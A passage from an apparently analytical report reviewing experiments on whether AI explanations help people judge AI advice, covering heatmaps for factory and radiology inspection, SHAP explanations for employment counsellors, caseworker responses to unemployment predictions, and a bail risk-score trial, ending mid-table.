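Even when people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations did little to help participants tell good advice from bad. Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below the AI's 73%. Written explanations were the most persuasive. With them, participants with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with AI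 experience were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time.

Spillner and colleagues analysed the data this way only after seeing that participants had skipped the explanations, and they didn't test the differences between these subgroups. They had also added the texts and bar charts in a second round with a different AI, so the change of AI may explain some of the apparent effect of format. But the text and the highlights were meant to show the same kind of information, so it is doubtful that the content alone persuaded participants.

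Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied calibrated reliance, which means following an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI's advice was wrong half the time, and about half the participants saw a feature attribution with it. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 0.995 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times, so the advice lowered their score by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12.

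Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase overreliance. In their model, an explanation makes the AI seem more transparent, and people who see it as transparent also consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, so they follow more wrong advice. But the researchers randomised only the explanation. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility afterwards with a questionnaire, and people who already liked the AI may have rated it highly on all three. The direct link between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.105. That corresponds to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person and could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.14).

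They also argue that transparency affects how people respond to wrong advice more than to right advice. But the total association between transparency and switching was almost the same for right advice (0.174) as for wrong advice (0.173). That looks more like the result for the beer reviews, where people became more willing to follow the AI whatever it recommended.

Neither experiment overturns the result of Bansal and colleagues, and both had to make the AI less accurate so that participants had enough errors to catch. Simple models predicted student dropout with more than 95% accuracy until Spillner and colleagues restricted them, and the car price model was right 98% of the time before Matschak and colleagues altered its inputs. An agency with a system that good would again face the problem of an AI that is more accurate than its officials.

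Berger and colleagues propose keeping the person's judgement separate from the AI's instead of explaining the AI to the person. The person and the AI each decide alone, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles the case. The researchers simulated this method by recombining answers from existing experiments. On the book reviews, the method was 2.2 points more accurate than showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 22% of the reviews needed a second person. On the beer reviews, the gain was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and 30% needed a second person.

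## Factory inspectors and radiologists, who did better with explanations

Explanations helped professionals who inspected images, although they added nothing measurable to a confidence score when people judged reviews. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with factory workers and one with radiologists. All participants saw an AI's score for each image, and about half also saw a heatmap colouring the parts most relevant to the score. The heatmaps raised accuracy in both experiments. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often, and only the factory workers also corrected more of the AI's errors.

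### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The first experiment took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Forty-eight employees with experience in quality control inspected the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrongly fitted component. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject them all, or about ten seconds per board. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did.

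The AI produced the score by comparing each photograph with photographs of faultless boards. The heatmap showed where the differences were, with unusual areas in yellow, orange or red and the rest in blue. Twenty-two workers saw only the score, and 26 saw both the score and the heatmap.

In the second experiment, in 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States examined 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed a lung lesion, and decided whether each one did. Sixty-one radiologists saw only the AI's score, while 52 also saw a heatmap from a method called GradCAM, which colours the regions that most influenced a neural network's prediction. A bright area on an X-ray therefore marked only what had mattered to the network, unlike the bright areas on the circuit boards, which marked visible differences from a good board.

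The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty images people caught and the share of faultless images they passed. Someone who passes everything scores only 50%, even if nearly all the images are faultless. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). In both experiments, people took about as long with heatmaps as without.

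| | Balanced accuracy | Defects or lesions found | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 88.6% | 82.0% | 93.5% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Factory, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Factory, AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% | – | – | 97.5% |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1% | 90.4% | 72.4% | 57.7% | 70.9% |
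| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 83.8% | 90.4% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 79.0% |
| Radiologists, AI alone | 82.2% | 71.4% | – | – | 90.0% |

The last column gives every image equal weight. The people's figures in that column can be calculated from the two columns before it and the AI's error counts, which Senoner and colleagues give in a supplement.

### Where the gains came from

The factory AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Workers who saw only the score corrected about four of those errors but rejected correct advice on nearly 13 other boards, making about 13 mistakes in all. Workers with heatmaps corrected almost all five errors and rejected correct advice on fewer than three boards, making about three mistakes in all. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. Correcting more of the AI's errors prevented only about half a mistake per worker, because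 the AI made so few.

Siemens could have obtained much of this gain without heatmaps. Workers who approved or rejected every board according to the score would have made five mistakes, fewer than half as many as the score-only group made. Telling workers how accurate the AI was might have persuaded more of them to follow it. Still, the heatmap group beat the AI alone by an average of 0.7 points in balanced accuracy, and 73% of its members outscored the AI. Since neither experiment compared these groups with people working unaided, the results can't establish full complementarity.

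The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps. They did better with heatmaps only because they raised fewer false alarms, on about 23% of the clear X-rays instead of 32%. They also overruled wrong advice slightly less often. Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefits of explanation to people following more right advice and overruling more wrong advice, but only the factory inspectors did both. The radiologists seem instead to have become more willing to agree with the AI in general. The rates for wrong advice are based on only five images in each experiment, so they could easily be different with another set.

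Whether the radiologists beat the AI depends on how mistakes are weighted. With heatmaps, they scored 1.6 points higher than the AI in balanced accuracy, but they judged 79% of the images correctly, compared with the AI's 90%. They found more of the lesions than the AI did but raised about three times as many false alarms. Balanced accuracy gives one missed lesion the same weight as about six false alarms here, because 7 of the X-rays showed lesions and 43 did not. That weighting may suit a hospital, where a false alarm leads to another scan. A benefits office looking for fraud might want nearly the opposite, since a false alarm there means accusing an innocent person.

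Heatmaps may not be the best way to mark an image either. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps harder to understand than a plain box around the suspicious area (2.73 against 3.67), and most doubted that heatmaps would speed up diagnosis. These are opinions, though, and the radiologists who used heatmaps were no slower than the others.

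### The cost of checking

A factory worker who sees only a score of 70 has to search the whole board to check it. With a heatmap, the worker can compare the bright spot with the same spot on the reference picture and see whether a component is missing or the AI has only flagged dust or a reflection, in which case the worker can overrule it. This takes much less effort than inspecting the whole board, which would explain why workers with heatmaps accepted more right advice and corrected more wrong advice.

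The researchers did not track where workers looked, so this is only a plausible explanation. When they repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of quality control, those workers gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps, nearly as much as the professionals. This is consistent with the explanation, because workers would not need that experience if the check consisted of comparing two pictures. By contrast, a radiologist who looks at the highlighted shadow on an X-ray still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

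Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from being right. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI, usually one that was right 80% of the time, suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze.

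Seeing the route reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In a small maze, finding the exit takes little more effort than following someone else's route. When the researchers wrote out the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), participants accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, presumably because tracing the list through the maze was tedious. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze made people accept fewer wrong answers.

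These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because whenever the AI chose the wrong exit, its route visibly passed through a wall. Officials can't count on every AI error coming with such a visible flaw. For one group of 15 participants, the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed the wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

### Laborious tasks and ambiguous ones

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, including teacher, professor and surgeon. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when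 they had no AI. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong advice less often. This benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones, people who saw highlights agreed with wrong advice slightly more often.

The evidence is thin. The trend across biographies was significant (*p* = 0.039), but when the researchers sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard, highlighting made no significant difference in any group. There was also no significant trend in accuracy.

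Even so, the two experiments are compatible, because their tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can recognise a valid route once it is drawn. A hard biography is as quick to read as an easy one, but it could describe either a teacher or a professor, and highlighting "university" doesn't show which. An explanation is most likely to help when the answer takes a lot of work to find but is easy to recognise, as with a missing component on a crowded circuit board.

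Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if people can use them to verify the answer, which leads to the same expectation. They add that verification can work in only one direction. If an AI says a maze has a way out and shows a route that crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. A person may also reject a right answer because its explanation is bad, and even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

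### Official tasks that resemble inspection

No experiment has sorted officials' tasks by how easily people can check the AI's advice, so applying these results to government is an inference. The closest match in government is checking a document against a listed requirement, such as comparing an applicant's payslip with an income limit.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Before ruling for the company claiming the debt, the court has to check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. The case files average about 55 pages, and court attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 92 cases and found that the court had rejected none, although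 six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews were unaided. In the other half, students saw a language model's assessment of whether the case met each requirement, with a short explanation and quotes from the passages it was based on, which they could open in the original file. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster. Accuracy on whether the creditor had sued in time rose from 78% to 88%, while the AI alone scored 87%. Students with the tool outscored the AI on six of the seven requirements by one to three points, but the difference was not statistically significant. They caught most of the AI's errors but accepted a few that unaided students avoided.

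This is encouraging for official work, but the experiment had no group that saw the AI's recommendations without the quotations. The AI alone was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so the recommendations could have produced the whole gain. Much of the improvement also came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. In the 11 reviews of cases with a fatal defect, students rejected the case eight times unaided and nine times with the tool. They became much better at noticing that a creditor had requested more than it originally claimed, catching 17 of 18 instances with the tool and 11 without it.

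*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers against a document. The 162 online participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three relevant passages from it, and a third saw a paragraph about the answer written by a language model. The written explanations were the fastest, at 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for the passages and 46 for the article.

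The written explanations were also the worst for finding errors. Judging from the published rates of accuracy and acceptance, participants caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article, 81% with the passages, and only 40% with the explanations. With the explanations they accepted nearly all the right answers, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups. The design probably exaggerated the harm. Irons and colleagues asked the language model to justify each answer, but told participants that it would explain whether the answer was right. Participants who saw these explanations also could not open the article.

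*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), an earlier experiment, similarly found that written explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. Citations only help people who follow them, however. In a fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI less tended to consult the underlying evidence, while those who trusted it more tended to use its explanation. The officials most likely to accept an error may therefore be the least likely to check the evidence.

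### What an official cannot check

Quotations from a file can't show that something is missing from it. If the system reports that no document proves who owns a debt, the official has to search the whole file to be sure. Information that never reached the file is even harder to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of automated review for American food benefits, assumes that AI can detect data-entry errors but not income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. In such a case, the recommendation to pay could be wrong even if every quoted figure were accurate.

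Predictions about people are even harder to check. Fok and Weld give the example of reoffending, which depends partly on circumstances that no record contains. An explanation that lists a defendant's previous convictions might help a judge notice one that belongs to someone else, but the judge still can't check the prediction itself. Predicting who will still be unemployed in a year has the same problem, since nobody knows the answer when the decision is due.

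## Employment counsellors using explained predictions with real jobseekers

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a European public employment service that checked predictions of long-term unemployment against what later happened. Counsellors in three job centres saw a model's prediction and the factors behind it, while counsellors in three others saw only the prediction. Those who saw the factors judged high-risk jobseekers less accurately, especially when a college education was one of the factors. With only six centres, though, some of the difference may have come from the centres rather than the explanations.

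When someone registers as unemployed, a counsellor must rate their risk of long-term unemployment (a year or more out of work involuntarily) as low, medium or high. The researchers trained a model to make the same assessment from 89 facts about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors saw the model's rating and the probability behind it. They kept the rating or replaced it with their own, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The 79 counsellors in the explained-advice centres also saw six factors behind the model's rating, identified by a method called SHAP, and the 77 in the advice-only centres did not. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed. No group worked without the model, so the experiment can't show whether the model itself helped.

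### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP is a form of feature attribution that takes the difference between a jobseeker's predicted risk and the average prediction, and divides it among the facts about that person. It is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the model's average prediction is 30%. The prediction rises to 50% for a jobseeker over 56, to 35% for one with a college degree, and to 65% for one over 56 with a degree. If we add age first, age contributes 20 points and the degree 15. If we add the degree first, the degree contributes 5 points and age 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so age gets 25 points and the degree 10, which add up to the full 35-point rise. With more than two facts, SHAP averages over every possible order.

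For a high rating, the screen listed the six facts that had raised the risk most. For a low rating, it listed the six that had lowered it most, and for a medium rating, three that had raised it and three that had lowered it. A counsellor who saw a high rating therefore saw only evidence for it, much like the readers of book reviews who saw only the words that supported the AI's answer.

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, describe two problems with SHAP. First, it splits credit between closely related facts. If the model also used years of work experience, which mostly rises with age, SHAP might split the 25 points between the two, and age could drop off the list. Second, SHAP describes the model, but people easily read it as a description of the world. "Over 56" on the screen means that age raised the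 model's output, but a counsellor may take it to mean that age keeps people out of work, and may disagree.

### How the researchers found the clash

Wan and colleagues used the advice-only centres to find out where counsellors and the model disagreed, because no explanation could have influenced anyone there. They first looked for a short list of facts that best predicted the model's ratings. The list included a college education, which was weakly associated with a higher risk. Its coefficient was about a ninth the size of the one for receiving a social integration subsidy.

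The researchers then looked for the facts that best predicted when counsellors raised or lowered the model's rating. A college education was the strongest predictor. Counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings and seldom raised them. It was the only fact on which the two lists clearly conflicted.

Wan and colleagues infer that counsellors believed a degree protects people from long-term unemployment. But nobody asked the counsellors, and someone who thought a degree made no difference would also have lowered a rating that counted it as a risk. The 2022 paper gives some support to this second explanation, because a college education is not among the seven facts it lists as the best predictors of counsellors' final ratings.

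The counsellors and the model could also both have been right. Graduates might find work sooner on average, perhaps because they are younger, but still take longer than otherwise similar non-graduates. The counsellors could not see this from SHAP, which showed only that a degree had counted against someone in the model's prediction.

### Accuracy on high-risk jobseekers

The main analysis covers 5,728 jobseekers whom the model rated as high risk. When a college education was not among the top six factors, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them. When it was, they were 13.9 points less accurate. Both figures control for the model's risk score and the quarter in which the jobseeker registered.

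Wan and colleagues think the display drew counsellors' attention to the fact the counsellors disputed and away from other facts that mattered. They did not measure attention, but they split the results by whether counsellors kept or overruled the high rating. The table shows the difference between the explained and advice-only centres in each situation, calculated by adding the published coefficients.

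| Counsellor's decision | College education among the six factors | Difference in accuracy (points) | Difference in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the high rating | No | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Kept the high rating | Yes | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Overruled it | No | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Overruled it | Yes | −19.2 | −0.06 |

A kept rating was right if the person stayed unemployed for a year, and an overruled one was right if the person didn't. If a better local job market helped people at the centres with explanations find work slightly more often, kept ratings there would be right less often and overruled ones more often, by about the same amount. The results showed this pattern when a college education was not on the list, with kept ratings right 2.4 points less often and overruled ones 2.3 points more often. The rest of the 3.5-point loss probably came from more frequent overruling,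 since overruled ratings were right much less often than kept ones. The general loss is therefore poor evidence that explanations made counsellors worse at judging people.

The results for graduates are harder to explain in this way, because counsellors' decisions were less accurate both when they kept a high rating and when they overruled it. Compared with the advice-only centres, more of the graduates whose high rating counsellors kept found work, and more of those whose rating they overruled stayed unemployed. A better job market for graduates would produce the first difference and a worse one the second, but neither would produce both. Counsellors who saw a degree listed as a risk seem to have become worse at choosing which graduates' ratings to overrule. The drop in accuracy for kept ratings is too imprecisely estimated to be certain, but this pattern is the best evidence for the paper's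 conclusion.

The same figures suggest that the counsellors' view of graduates was partly right. Overruling a high rating improves on the model only if the new rating is right more than half the time. In the advice-only centres, when a college education was not a top factor, the counsellors' new ratings were right 43 percentage points less often than the ratings they kept. Overruling could therefore have improved on the model only if the kept ratings were right more than 93% of the time, which is unlikely. When a college education was a top factor, the gap was only 16 points, so the kept ratings needed to be right more than about 66% of the time. In the centres that received explanations, the gap for these graduates was 28 points, which raises the threshold to about 78%.

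So the explanation may have made counsellors worse at one of the few kinds of correction they made fairly well. Wan and colleagues don't report how often the ratings that counsellors kept were right, so it is unclear whether overruling helped in either group. They accept that counsellors' beliefs could improve decisions if those beliefs contained information the model lacked. *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found signs that counsellors in Flanders do have valuable private information about jobseekers' prospects.

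### Six centres in a pandemic

Wan and colleagues randomised whole centres because technical limits prevented them from randomising counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the three centres with explanations had the three worst results, this would happen by chance one time in 20, or one in ten if we count extreme results in either direction. The published *p* value for the 10.4-point effect is below 0.001, but the evidence is a good deal weaker than that suggests, because the paper mentions no adjustment for jobseekers at the same centre sharing counsellors and a job market.

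According to the 2022 paper, the counsellors in the two groups did not differ significantly in age, education, length of service or gender, but they did differ in how many jobseekers they saw each month (*p* = 0.04). A comparison of the same centres before the experiment would have shown whether counsellors in the three centres given explanations were already worse at judging graduates.

The analysis also leaves out everyone the model rated as low or medium risk. The six centres recorded 44,882 registrations during the experiment, about eight times the number of high-risk predictions analysed. Explanations might have helped counsellors spot people whose risk the model rated too low. An earlier analysis of this experiment, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), found a "negligible effect" of explanations on the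 quality of decisions. It was probably published before the final outcomes were available, so it may have measured quality differently. But the two results are compatible if the harm was confined to a small group of jobseekers.

The pandemic affected the outcomes of everyone in the experiment. Even someone who registered in October 2019 had to look for work through most of 2020. Final ratings of high-risk jobseekers were about eight points more accurate for people who registered in the first half of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019, presumably because more of the 2020 group stayed unemployed. The adjustment for the quarter removes changes that affected all six centres equally, but not those that hit tourist towns harder than industrial ones, or waiters harder than accountants. Counsellors' belief that graduates find work easily might also have been more accurate in an ordinary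 year.

Accuracy is also hard to measure because the rating may change the outcome. If a counsellor gives extra help to someone rated as high risk and that person finds a job, the rating counts as a mistake. It also counts as a mistake if a counsellor lowers a graduate's risk rating and the graduate then gets less help and stays unemployed. If explanations made counsellors act more decisively on their ratings, measured accuracy could fall even though their judgement was no worse.

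### Confidence

When the explanation listed a college education and counsellors kept the model's high rating, they were more confident than counsellors without explanations, but no more accurate. Wan and colleagues suggest that the list cleared up their confusion about why the model had given the rating. When counsellors overruled such a rating, explanations did not raise their confidence.

In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues tested whether counsellors feel more confident when the listed factors match the ones they use themselves. They counted how many of the six factors were among the seven facts that best predicted counsellors' final ratings. The effect of explanations on confidence was 0.28 points higher on the five-point scale when at least four factors matched than when none did. They call this confirmation bias. Dutch police officers also trusted advice more when it fitted their own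 view.

But nearly all of that difference came from the lists with no matches. When a list had no matches, counsellors who saw explanations were 0.25 points less confident than those who did not, and when it had at least four, they were only 0.03 points more confident. Unfamiliar reasons seem to have lowered counsellors' confidence more than familiar ones raised it, which may be good if an unfamiliar list is a reason to look again. The counsellors had also seen the model's rating before giving their own, so the seven facts partly reflect the model's reasoning.

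The two papers are hard to reconcile on cases in which counsellors lowered the rating. In the 2022 paper, explanations increased confidence more when they listed at least two of the facts that usually led counsellors to lower ratings, such as a college education. In the 2024 paper, listing a college education had the opposite effect when counsellors overruled a high rating. The earlier analysis also includes medium ratings that counsellors changed to low. This may explain the difference, but if so, the result depends on how the researchers group the cases.

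*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found, in a laboratory, that explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The published statistics imply that there were only about 27 participants. *Expl(AI)ned* reports that people shown a feature attribution gave more weight to the facts it emphasised, but changed their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers also interpret as confirmation bias.

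Explaining predictions with examples of similar cases might avoid some of this. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a think-aloud experiment, found that such examples led to better decisions than feature attributions, which increased overreliance without improving decisions. For a jobseeker with a degree, an employment service could show the counsellor what happened to earlier graduates of about the same age. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors why the model might link a degree with higher risk, and which past ratings turned out to be wrong. The counsellors in their experiment never received such feedback.

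### Swiss caseworkers and the easy cases

An accurate rating helps jobseekers only if it changes what the service does for them. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied this in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where an algorithm predicted how many days each new jobseeker would stay unemployed. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify and support people at risk of long-term unemployment early.

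The experiment covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After the first meeting, the caseworker estimated how long the person would be unemployed. The software then showed the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of the cases. Because each caseworker handled cases with and without the prediction, differences between offices can't explain the results, as they might in the six-centre experiment. According to *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry for economics trials, the screen put the prediction next to the caseworker's own estimate, along with a "job chances barometer". It did not explain the prediction, so the experiment tests only the effect of seeing one.

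The predictions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates. In the official evaluation, *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung*, Arni and Schiprowski (2015) attribute this poor accuracy partly to the data. When they built the algorithm, 90% of the people in the data were still unemployed, so they had to fill in the missing durations. Caseworkers nevertheless judged 66% of the predictions realistic, which suggests that plausibility is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

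Caseworkers gave a second estimate about three months later, though only 1,174 cases have both estimates. When the algorithm predicted 90 days or less, caseworkers who had seen the prediction lowered their estimates by about 24 days more than those who had not, though this figure is imprecise. Predictions of more than 180 days hardly changed their estimates.

Caseworkers spent more time on people about whom they had become more optimistic, although the canton had planned for them to spend less. Seeing a prediction of 90 days or less made them about six percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. Predictions of more than 180 days made no clear difference. The predictions also did not systematically change how often caseworkers assigned people to training and other programmes, how many applications they required, or how often they imposed sanctions.

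The extra meetings may have helped the people the algorithm had marked as needing help least. Among these jobseekers, who were predicted to find work quickly, the share who found work within three months was 6.6 percentage points higher when caseworkers saw the prediction. By twelve months the advantage was no longer clear. Later earnings were no lower, so people don't seem to have rushed into worse jobs.

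The experiment shows that officials can take in a prediction and then do the opposite of what was intended. An explanation that made caseworkers' estimates more accurate would not by itself have sent help to the right people. Because the predictions were so inaccurate, the experiment can't show what caseworkers would do with accurate ones.

Predictions can help officials direct their effort better. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which some American child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. Those with the algorithm shifted investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%.

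### Avoiding blame

Arni and Körtner think the Swiss caseworkers were protecting themselves from blame. Supervisors monitor how quickly jobseekers find work, and half of each office's performance score depends on it. Without a prediction, a caseworker can attribute a long spell of unemployment to a difficult case. But if the algorithm has predicted 60 days, a spell of 200 days looks like the caseworker's fault.

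In their model, the prediction sets a benchmark *t* for how long the case should take. If the caseworker expects the person to be unemployed for *b* days without extra help, and *b* is longer than *t*, avoiding blame requires shortening the spell by a share of

1 − *t*/*b*.

Suppose a caseworker treats the predicted length of a jobseeker's unemployment as a benchmark to meet, and the prediction is 80 days. If the caseworker expects 100 days, they have to shorten the spell by a fifth, which a few extra meetings might achieve. If they expect 300 days, they would have to shorten it by almost three-quarters and may decide there is no point in trying. If the prediction is 200 days and the caseworker expects 100, no extra effort is needed. Effort should therefore rise most when both the prediction and the caseworker's own estimate are short. In those cases, seeing the prediction raised the share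 of people with an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points.

Caseworkers held more early meetings with jobseekers they expected to find work quickly only when the algorithm had also predicted that they would. Caseworkers who had not seen a prediction showed no such preference. Arni and Körtner therefore argue against the usual explanation for favouring easy cases, that officials are cream-skimming, or concentrating on people who will improve their performance figures.

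The blame account fits these results, but it assumes that supervisors saw the predictions and used them to judge caseworkers. Arni and Körtner give no data on whether they did. Two years earlier, in *Algorithmic Predictions and Bureaucratic Behavior Adjustment*, Körtner and Arni (2024) suggested both badly aligned performance incentives and avoidance of blame as possible causes. The trial entered the public register only in June 2026, long after it ended, so the registration can't show that the researchers expected this pattern.

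A simpler possibility is that when caseworkers were already optimistic, a short prediction convinced them that one more meeting would be enough to get the person into work. This too would produce the largest effect where the caseworker and the algorithm agreed. An employment service could tell the two explanations apart by hiding the predictions from the supervisors of a random half of its caseworkers. If fear of blame is the cause, the caseworkers in that half should not hold the extra meetings.

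## A judge with and without a risk score, compared with the score alone

A trial at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, included unaided decisions, unlike the six-centre experiment with employment counsellors. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the trial to compare a judge alone, a judge with a risk score, and the score alone. They found no sign that the score made the judge more accurate, and concluded that the score alone would have done worse than the judge. But the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, and the comparison with the score alone depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

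At a hearing soon after an arrest, the judge can release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail, which the person must pay before leaving jail. A computer calculated the score for every case, but the judge received it only for a random half. The experiment ran from mid-2017 to 2019, according to slides from a talk by Imai (2025), a co-author of the paper. The analysis covers 1,891 cases, 948 with the score and 943 without.

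Ben-Michael and colleagues do not say how many judges took part. They describe the same judge deciding with and without the score, but also refer to "judges". If there was only one, the results may reflect that judge's habits as much as the effect of the score.

In cases with the score, the judge saw ratings of three risks (missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime) and an overall recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. With or without the score, the judge might have a police officer's affidavit about the arrest and hear from the defence lawyer about the person's job or family.

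### How far the score explains itself

The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for a person's age and criminal history. Imai's slides give the full table:

| Fact about the person | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony) | 1 |
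| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

A 21-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence who has a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year gets 4 points for the risk of missing court, 7 for new crime and 2 for violent crime. The system converts the first two totals to ratings of 4 and 5 on six-point scales. It does not flag a risk of violence, which requires at least four points. A fixed formula then combines these results with local considerations, such as the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, to produce the recommendation.

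The table fully explains the ratings because, like the Dutch business rules, it is the method that produces them. A judge who knows the table can see how a mistake in the record would change the ratings. If the missed hearing belonged to somebody else, they would drop to 3 and 4. But the table doesn't explain why a pending charge should count for three points, and it can't show whether this 21-year-old will commit a crime.

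The trial did not test whether any of this openness helped, because the judge received the ratings and recommendation together or received nothing.

### The outcomes nobody observes

To count the judge's errors, researchers need to know how each person would have behaved on a signature bond. If the judge grants one and police then arrest the person for a new crime, the release counts as an error. Demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it is also an error, but nobody can observe how that person would have behaved without bail. This is called the selective labels problem because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes become known.

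Cash bail doesn't always lead to detention, because some people pay and go home. But their behaviour after paying doesn't show what they would have done on a signature bond. Researchers also can't assume that they would have behaved like people with similar records who were released on a signature bond, because the judge may have demanded cash bail over something in the affidavit that is missing from the data.

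Randomising the advice solves part of the problem. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases without the score and 100 with it, and *N* people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The figures here are invented:

| Cases | Without the score | With the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (error) | 20 | 18 | −2 |
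| Signature bond, no new crime | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| Cash bail, would have stayed out of trouble (error) | *N* − 55 | *N* − 57 | −2 |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | 80 − *N* | 82 − *N* | +2 |

The difference in needless demands for bail between the two groups can be calculated even though the number in each group is unknown. If the judge with the score released two more people who stayed out of trouble, then two fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble must have faced cash bail. With the score, the judge therefore made four fewer errors per 100 cases, whatever *N* is.

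This doesn't work for the score alone, which never decided a case. Researchers have to compare its recommendations with what the judge did. The 943 cases that the judge decided without seeing the score divide as follows:

| Score's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
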